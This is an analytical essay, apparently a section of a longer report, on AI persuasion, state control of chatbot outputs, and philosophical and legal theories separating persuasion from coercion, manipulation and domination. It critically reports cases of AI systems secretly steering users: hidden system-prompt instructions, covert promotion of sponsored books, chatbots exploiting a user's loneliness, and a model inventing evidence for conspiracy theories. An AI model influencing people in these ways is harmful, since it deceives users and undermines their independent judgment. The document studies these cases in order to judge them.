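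With either tool, the ruler may no longer know what people think. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a government that uses censorship and repression together but limits censorship in order to stay informed. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) examines an older argument that repression can make a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. A government that bans chatbots from discussing a subject may likewise lose a way to learn that people are worried about it.

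### When several persuaders compete

Real rival sources are seldom as truthful as the one in the example, and they usually want something as well. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in a theoretical paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, show that adding more biased advisers does not always give people more information. Adding advisers reliably helps if each one can supply on its own anything the others have left out. Their *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) finds that more competition tends to bring out more information when advisers have that freedom. An adviser who wants the tram rejected will then reveal the cost that the tram's supporters left out.

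Output control takes this freedom away. China has more than 1,200 approved AI services, which compete hard on price and quality, but they all have to follow the same rules on Taiwan's independence. A user who consults ten of them on that subject is in effect consulting only one. A broad rule on outputs can therefore stop competition from giving users different views, even if the number of services stays the same.

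Competition between chatbots could otherwise work well even if none of them is impartial. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults medical chatbots from several drug companies. Each chatbot favours better treatments, but also its owner's drug. Each drug has only one manufacturer, so the biases cancel out if all the companies take part.

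The general condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's own. Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain further assumptions, the user then does about as well as with a single chatbot that fully shares her interests. In one version she consults all the companies' chatbots, and in another she tries each and keeps the best. They also found some evidence that such mixes exist, since a mix of several language models matched individual people's answers on a large set of opinion polls better than any single model did. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that competition can stop companies from exploiting private, personalised conversations.

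These results hold only if users, or someone acting for them, know how each chatbot behaves. The doctor can compare treatments, but a person asking about a tram line cannot easily tell which answer left something out. Biases that all the companies share also don't cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly leaned the same way when they edited posts, and a law that applies to every company also pushes their models in the same direction. Companies competing for users may also find that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

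### Who has the strongest systems

Political campaigns can also compete through chatbots. If the effects of opposing persuaders subtract, two campaigns using the same AI would gain nothing from people who talk to both, and a campaign using AI against elite debaters would gain 4.6 points, the AI's lead in the contest. No one has shown that the effects subtract this way, and they may not if people best remember the side they heard last.

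Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The best systems may go to those who already have the most money, such as large companies, rich campaigns and governments. Or, if everyone gets access, power could shift to the companies that supply the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. In a campaign over a tram line, for example, a supplier whose model argues well for the line but refuses to argue against it has influenced the campaign, even though both sides pay the same price.

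The first danger seems limited as far as model quality is concerned. In the earlier British experiments, much larger models were only slightly more persuasive, and a small free model could match a leading commercial one. Free models also give suppliers less control over any campaign that can run its own system. Cheap AI could also help small charities and local activists who can't afford professional persuaders.

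Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that how many people see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. A campaign whose model is half as persuasive but reaches ten times as many people has five times the total effect. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, as does a government that can decide which chatbots the public may use. Control over access therefore probably gives more power than a small lead in persuasiveness.

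### What rulers might do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what rulers would want the public to believe if AI made opinion easy to change. The ruler needs majority support for each policy but does not know which policy will suit it next year. If 90% of the public supports trams and the ruler later prefers roads, it has to change the minds of 40% of the public. If the public is evenly split, it has to change very few minds. In the model, a single ruler therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and easier persuasion brings the split about sooner. Kunievsky calls this even split polarisation, but it does not imply that people hate each other.

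Two rivals who take turns in power must also consider that an evenly split public is just as easy for the next ruler to move. Suppose a rival would pay to change the minds of at most 10% of the public. A majority of 60% is then safe, and today's ruler may try to build one. In Kunievsky's main numerical example, costs rise with the square of the distance moved, so if AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, the rival can afford to move 20% and the safe majority becomes 70%. If persuasion becomes 25 times cheaper, only unanimity is safe. If it becomes cheaper still, no majority is safe, and opinion drifts back towards an even split.

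In the experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinion faded within months, which suggests that a ruler would have to keep paying just to hold a majority. In the model, by contrast, rulers can pay to shift public opinion, and it then stays put until someone pays to shift it again.

Kunievsky also assumes that both rivals face the same persuasion costs. A government that decides which chatbots may operate, and what they may say, could use cheap AI persuasion itself while keeping its opponents' costs high. If its opponents could afford to sway only 10% of the public, a 60% majority would stay safe however cheap persuasion became for the government.

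## What separates persuasion from coercive thought control

A woman who supports a new tram line because a chatbot convinced her will vote the same way as one who supports it because she fears losing her job if she opposes it. Their votes don't show whether anyone has wronged them, so we have to look at how each came to her position. Philosophers have separate theories of coercion, manipulation and domination, and international law contains a right to freedom of thought that allows no exceptions. Each covers some kinds of AI influence but not others.

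### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in simplified form. Suppose an employer wants a worker to sign the pro-tram petition. He coerces her if he tells her he will make refusing worse for her than signing, she believes him, and she signs partly for that reason. If she refuses anyway, he has only attempted coercion. The chatbot that gave her passenger figures attached no penalty to disagreeing, so it did not coerce her, however much it changed her mind.

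Threats and offers have the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless she pays. The difference is that refusing the robber leaves her worse off than her baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in, whereas refusing the travel agent only leaves her without a holiday she never had.

The baseline is harder to set where mistreatment is routine. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on the subject, asks whether the proposal would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, and whether she has any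 reasonable choice but to give in.

China's prior approval raises the same difficulty. An official could call it an offer, since companies there no longer expect to release a chatbot without approval. On Wertheimer's approach, the answer depends on whether a company has a right to release an unapproved chatbot, which is what the two sides dispute. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a baseline easier to apply. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, explains his objection to Nozick, which is that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt instead considers how the person would fare without the other party's contribution. Without the slave owner there would be no beating, and without the regulator the company could release its chatbot, so both proposals are threats.

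A coercive rule is not necessarily wrong. Criminal law works largely through threats, and Kant defended such coercion as a way to stop people from interfering with others' freedom.

Nozick's analysis also leaves out direct force. A filter that deletes a chatbot's answer stops the user without threatening her or pressuring her into a choice, much as a locked door would. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises philosophers for concentrating on pressure through threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prison, which holds inmates by walls as well as by penalties for escaping. A chatbot service that blocks answers and suspends users who keep asking for them likewise combines direct force with the threat of a penalty.

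### Whether force can change a belief

A threat can change what people do, but people can't choose to believe something just to avoid a fine. John Locke used this point in 1689 to argue that punishing people for their religion was irrational. His critic Jonas Proast replied that force could still work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. State control of AI outputs also works indirectly, but by removing arguments. The state threatens the company, and users form their beliefs from what the company leaves in.

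A government that threatens the users themselves may silence them without changing what they believe. John Stuart Mill wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". A person who disguises her opinion still holds it and can act on it when the pressure ends.

*The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by Joseph Raz helps explain what is wrong with removing arguments even when nobody threatens the reader. Raz argued that people can run their own lives only if they have the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are minor ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A hundred chatbots that differ in tone and price but all omit the same criticism of the government leave their users in a similar position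 on that subject.

Philosophers disagree about which options matter for autonomy. Raz thought autonomy valuable only in the pursuit of good things, so a person who loses a bad option loses nothing of value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this too strong. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects. The dispute matters here because a government can always describe the opinions it removes as bad. Raz's own view offers little support for such removals, because in his 1986 chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* he accepts the principle that the law may use coercion only to prevent harm, and he wants the state to maintain the conditions for pluralism.

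### Hidden influence and open pressure

Unlike coercion, manipulation often goes unnoticed by the person it targets. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Manipulation may cost her money, but they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and election messages based on psychological profiles.

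The chatbot that keeps mentioning housebound pensioners to a woman who dreads being alone fits this definition, as long as she doesn't realise what it is doing. The assistant that promoted or criticised basic income fits only half of it, because the instruction was secret but the remarks did not target any particular weakness in the user.

Robert Noggle objects that people often manipulate each other openly. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, lists ten tactics that one person might use on another. Some involve deceit, such as making the target doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's. Others are obvious to the target, such as nagging, or threatening to sulk and withdraw friendship if the target chooses differently. An AI companion that sends tearful messages whenever its user tries to log off would also be openly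 manipulative.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle proposes that trickery and open pressure can both be manipulation because both lead the person into a mistake. A trick gives her a false belief or a misplaced emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgment. On this account, manipulation is often concealed because mistakes are easier to induce in someone who isn't watching for them, but it doesn't have to be.

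Others define manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person understand the reasons that bear on her choice. This definition suits AI better than those that require deliberate scheming. In the reward-modelling experiments, software picked whichever reply had the highest predicted effect on opinion, whether that reply worked by informing people or by confusing them. However, the definition would also cover much ordinary advertising and campaigning.

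### Power that nobody has used

All these theories concern what one person does to another. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even if nobody does anything to them. His example is a slave with a kind master who never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he has reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls it domination when one party has the power to interfere in another's choices without having to consider that person's interests or opinions.

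The owner of a popular chatbot may be in a similar position. Suppose a company has never slanted an answer about politics but could do so at any time by adding a line to the system prompt. The company has not persuaded, manipulated or coerced its users, but they depend on its restraint. Pettit also holds that interference can occur without domination. A law that people can challenge in court and repeal through voting may restrict them without putting them at anyone's mercy.

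Critics reply that almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else, so the mere possibility can't matter much. A gang of neighbours could rob the woman in the tram example, yet she doesn't feel dominated by them. The usual answer is that the police would pursue the neighbours, but nobody would pursue a master. Whether a chatbot company dominates its users therefore depends largely on whether outsiders could detect a slant and penalise the company for it. Users who can easily switch to another service also have some protection that a slave lacks.

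### Why a state may not suppress speech because it persuades

If AI systems can persuade people on this scale, a government may want to suppress the persuasion. Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) makes the classic argument against allowing this. Scanlon held that a state may not justify restricting speech on the grounds that listeners will come to hold false beliefs, or that they will act badly because the speech convinced them the act was worth doing. But he thought the state may stop a man from publishing a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to do harm and not just a reason to do it.

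Scanlon argues that people who see themselves as autonomous must decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons. They may defer to an expert only if they have their own grounds for trusting her. So they could not give the state authority to protect them from false beliefs by choosing what they hear. Because the argument concerns listeners, it applies to a chatbot's output even if a court decides that the chatbot has no speech rights.

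Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, turned a similar idea into what he called the persuasion principle, which forbids the government to restrict speech because it fears the speech will persuade people. The Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains that this applies even if the speech might persuade them to do something harmful or illegal. Strauss compared suppression to lying. A government that lies to citizens to win support for a tram takes over part of their reasoning, and so does one that hides the arguments against the tram.

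Chinese regulation takes almost the opposite approach. It places extra duties on services with "public opinion properties" because they might influence people, which is the one reason a government may not use under Strauss's principle.

The two theories differ on false AI persuasion. Read literally, Scanlon's 1972 principle protects it, since false belief is one of the harms he ruled out as a reason to restrict speech. He later decided that the principle went too far, partly because it would make advertising hard to regulate. Strauss counts only appeals to reason as persuasion, so his principle doesn't protect deliberate lies. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) notes that theories based on autonomy tend to support restrictions on deception, at least when the restrictions are meant to protect the people who would be deceived. The case for protecting a chatbot that invents evidence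 for a conspiracy theory is therefore weak under these theories. American law is more cautious about restricting lies. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected a general rule that false statements are unprotected.

Hidden persuasion is a mixed case. When the stealth assistant remarked that a basic income would help people between jobs, the remark was an ordinary argument, but users didn't know why they were reading it. A government could require the company to disclose the instruction without suppressing the argument, and neither Scanlon nor Strauss gives much reason to object to that.

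Strauss admitted that following his principle may sometimes have consequences too severe to accept, and that it addresses wrongs by the government but neglects comparable wrongs by private parties. The second weakness is serious for chatbots, because the companies that can slant millions of answers are usually private.

### Freedom of thought in international law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people practise a religion, for example to protect public safety, but they may never limit thought. Article 4 bars states from suspending the right, even in a national emergency. The covenant does, however, let states restrict speech under the conditions in Article 19.

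One reason for the difference is that a thought harms nobody until someone acts on it, and the state can then deal with the act. The drafters also gave freedom of thought a special status. René Cassin, the French delegate during the drafting of the earlier Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called it the origin of all other rights.

Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so no competing interest can justify interfering with it, and its scope depends on what counts as interference. If an advertisement for breakfast cereal interfered with freedom of thought, no government could allow it for any reason. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the United Nations to set out the right's content in full. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed four elements: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish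 them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and the state should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. The report collects the views of scholars and interest groups and does not bind any state.

Shaheed describes three impermissible ways to alter thought. Coercion includes threats of violence or punishment, and also restrictions on education, medical care or employment. The covenant's drafters said that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". Modification means changing the brain directly without consent, for example with drugs. Manipulation controls a person's psychological processes, and here the boundary is least settled. Shaheed suggests asking:

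- whether the person gave free and informed consent;
- whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence;
- whether the influencer used greater power to promote one account and exclude others;
- whether the influence caused or was meant to cause harm.

Some commentators think manipulation requires harm, while others think it can violate the right even when it serves a good end. The EU's ban on manipulative AI follows the first view and applies only to significant harm. On the second view, the tram chatbot that exploits a woman's loneliness wrongs her even if the tram would benefit her.

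Courts have rarely tested any of this. The UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the covenant, usually decides such cases under other rights. Its clearest ruling on forced changes of opinion concerned Yong-Joo Kang, a prisoner whom South Korea kept in solitary confinement for 13 years. The authorities treated prisoners better if they renounced communism, which Kang refused to do. In 2003, the Committee found that South Korea had violated both his freedom of thought and his freedom of opinion. The case did not involve AI, but it gives a legal example of coercive thought control, in which an authority makes relief from suffering depend on what a person believes.

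Shaheed's fourth element could support a right to uncensored chatbots. He quotes a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, who argued that people cannot think freely without necessary information. But others warned him that governments could use a duty to provide good conditions for thought as an excuse to control the media. A ministry could also claim to be fulfilling that duty by removing "harmful" answers from every chatbot.

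### Thought reform and what a chatbot lacks

Shaheed mentions camps in Xinjiang, in western China, where detained Uyghurs reportedly have to memorise and recite official documents. In the mid-1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through similar programmes, called "thought reform", in Chinese prisons and colleges. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he identified eight features of such places and offered them as a way to judge whether another environment deserves the word "brainwashing".

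| Feature | In thought reform | In an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Authorities control all communication | Missing, since the user can close it and read something else |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders provoke behaviour that seems spontaneous, for a higher purpose | Hidden instructions can make a remark seem spontaneous |
| Demand for purity | Constant guilt and shame about wrong thoughts | Missing |
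| Cult of confession | People must confess, even to crimes they did not commit | Users confide a lot, but nobody makes them |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine | Missing, unless filters block the questions |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases end discussion | Possible, as in answers full of official wording |
| Doctrine over person | The doctrine overrides people's own experience | Mostly missing |
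| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who deserves to exist | Missing |

Lifton considered milieu control the most basic feature of thought reform, on which all the others depend. It means controlling what people see, hear, read and write, and eventually what they say to themselves. A chatbot lacks this control because users who dislike its answers can ask someone else, and it can't punish them or keep them in the room. Even in prison, the authorities' control was never complete, and few of the Westerners Lifton interviewed kept their new beliefs after leaving China.

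A state that controls every chatbot, newspaper and search engine comes closer to milieu control, but its citizens still talk to family members who may disagree with it. Someone whose only regular conversation is with an AI companion has also lost some outside contact, through loneliness rather than force. Neither case is thought reform, but both weaken the protection that chatbot users normally get from outside contact.

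Lifton also noted that the authorities saw no need to hide their control, because they believed they alone possessed the truth. Openness can make an influence easier to resist, but it does not justify cutting people off from other views.

### Five tests

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any attempt to influence people:

1. Does resisting bring a penalty? (Nozick, with Frankfurt's baseline)
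2. Does the influence offer reasons that the person can weigh, and are they honest? (Strauss and Noggle)
3. Can the person tell who is trying to influence her, and in which direction? (Susser and colleagues)
4. Can she get other views or use another service? (Raz and Lifton)
5. Can she, or someone acting for her, challenge whoever holds the power? (Pettit)

The list omits harm because a lie is still a lie even if it harms no one, though harm does affect how much an influence matters and what the law should do about it. The list also omits consent because the questions about openness and alternatives already cover most of it. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about or refuse one they can't avoid.

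The table applies the tests to six cases, with the conspiracy dialogues split by which side the chatbot took. The target is a developer in the last three rows and a user in the rows above them.

| Case | Penalty | Honest reasons | Open | Alternatives | Can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue against a conspiracy theory | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dialogue for a conspiracy theory | No | Often not | Partly | Yes | Partly |
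| Stealth assistant | No | Some, but brief | No | Yes | Not without discovery |
| Grok's added instruction | No | Hardly any | No | Yes | Only after exposure |
| Chinese prior approval | Yes | A command | Partly | No, for public services at home | Little |
| US purchasing conditions | Loss of business | A command, with stated reasons | Mostly | Yes, private customers | Yes |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes, fines | A command, with stated reasons | Yes | Yes, other techniques | Yes, in court |

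The dialogues that debunk conspiracy theories are the clearest case of persuasion here, because people could see the evidence and answer it, and nothing happened to those who kept their belief. The entry for the stealth assistant describes a company covertly influencing its customers, who would have no consent form to warn them.

Users could contest Grok's secret instruction only because its odd results gave it away.

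China's prior-approval system is coercive towards developers on any reasonable reading. It is to the system's credit that the rules are public, but a company that fails the officials' own test questions and isn't told why has little it can contest, even if it has a formal right to do so.

Whether the US purchasing conditions are offers or threats depends on the baseline. If the baseline is never having had the government as a customer, a company that loses the contract is no worse off, so the condition is an unattractive offer. If the company already has a contract and has built part of its business on it, cancellation makes it worse off than it expected, which looks like a threat on Nozick's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar problem with highway money that American states receive only if they pass certain laws. Some philosophers think an offer can coerce when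 the recipient can't reasonably refuse it. The large AI companies probably can refuse, since most of their customers are private, but a small contractor with one federal client may not.

### Where the tests disagree

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because the tests detect different wrongs. The stealth assistant fails on openness, though it imposes no penalty and leaves people free to go elsewhere. The Chinese rules are more open but far more coercive, so judging by transparency alone would wrongly rank them as the better of the two.

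How much an influence changes opinion doesn't determine whether it passes the tests either, because the tests concern how it works. One open conversation about basic income was more respectful than eight weeks of secret remarks, and it also moved opinion much further.

A chatbot company that has never slanted its chatbot's answers passes every test except perhaps the last. Its users may have a complaint on Pettit's theory, but not on Nozick's, since nobody has threatened them. Pettit's theory seems more useful for setting rules in advance than for assigning blame. An audit or a duty to publish system prompts can reduce the owner's power before anyone abuses it, but the company has not yet done anything to be blamed for.

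The EU's ban and China's prior approval rules both clearly fail the penalty test, because both threaten companies. But the ban is open, allows appeals and leaves other ways to persuade people. It also protects users from influence that would itself fail the tests, and Kant defended coercion of that kind. Anyone who accepts the ban therefore needs a reason other than "coercion" to object to China's rules.

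Coercive thought control, as used here, requires force, threats or closed conditions, so only the tests for penalties and alternatives can establish it. Influence that fails only the tests for honesty or openness is manipulation. Manipulation can still be more serious than coercion. For example, a chatbot that secretly misleads ten million people about an election may do more damage than a mayor who threatens one employee.

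### Coercing a developer is not coercing its users

In the last three rows of the table, the state puts pressure on a company, but the effect on users is different. When a Chinese company trains its chatbot to leave out the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the company acts under threat, but no one has threatened a student in Chengdu who reads the answer. The answer leaves her without a fact, which in Raz's terms gives her fewer options, and it also misleads her if it seems complete.

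A user also becomes a target of coercion if the service threatens to suspend or report her for asking a question. Chinese rules allow suspension and reporting in some circumstances, so coercion there can reach users as well as developers. Each still needs separate evidence. A regulator's letter proves pressure on the company, while the evidence of fear among users would be the questions they stop asking.

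A company under no pressure can manipulate its users, as in the e-book experiment, where a chatbot secretly promoted sponsored titles. A state can also coerce a company in ways that leave users freer, by forcing it to disclose its instructions or to let customers take their data elsewhere. An output rule should therefore be judged separately by its effect on the company and its effect on users. A rule that threatens a company in order to keep facts from users wrongs the users even if the company is happy to comply.

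As Proast explained in the seventeenth century, a government can use force on one part of the process of forming beliefs and leave belief to follow. A common defence of output control, that nobody forces citizens to believe anything, is therefore irrelevant, even though it is true of the student in Chengdu.

### Persuasion strong enough to defeat judgment

The hardest objection to the whole distinction involves a chatbot that doesn't exist yet, one so persuasive that it could bring almost anyone to almost any conclusion within an hour. It would say openly that it wants to change the user's mind, give reasons, make no threats and let the user leave. It could pass all five tests, yet the people who talked to it would no longer seem to be thinking for themselves. In one respect they might be worse off than Mill's silenced dissenters, who at least kept their opinions.

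One reply is that present systems fall well short of this. In the contest with human experts, about half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position still didn't support it afterwards, and most of the effect later faded. But the objection concerns what AI systems might become, and they are improving.

A better reply starts from the test about reasons. A person uses her judgment only if bad arguments tend to move her less than good ones. So we can ask whether the same chatbot could have moved her just as far towards the opposite conclusion. If it could, then the quality of its reasons made no difference, and the influence is manipulation even though it is open. The conspiracy experiments seem to show this, since a model without safeguards raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it.

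That reading is probably too pessimistic. Many of the claims made for the conspiracies were false, and most people had no way to know. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented laboratory report is responding sensibly to what she has heard. A model required to be accurate lost most of its power to promote conspiracies but little of its power to debunk them. People still judged fairly well when the chatbot gave them accurate information. This suggests that deception is the more urgent danger at present, and laws can address it without a theory of what makes an argument irresistible.

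A sufficiently capable system could still mislead a particular person using only accurate facts, by choosing from thousands the twenty that would lead that person to the wrong conclusion. The best protection against this is another source with the opposite aim, so the test about alternatives matters more as persuasion gets stronger. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed their effect. But rival sources can't help if a government has blocked them or the first chatbot has persuaded the user not to consult them.

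Strauss's exception for severe consequences would allow a state to step in if even this failed. But an official who may ban arguments for being too persuasive could ban the most effective arguments against the government. Some existing laws avoid this danger by giving people time away from the persuader, without requiring anyone to decide which side is right. In many countries, customers can cancel a contract with a doorstep seller within days of signing it, even if the seller told the truth. Some countries also forbid campaigning on the day before an election. Such rules would do much less against a chatbot that people consult every day, because its users would have no time away from it.
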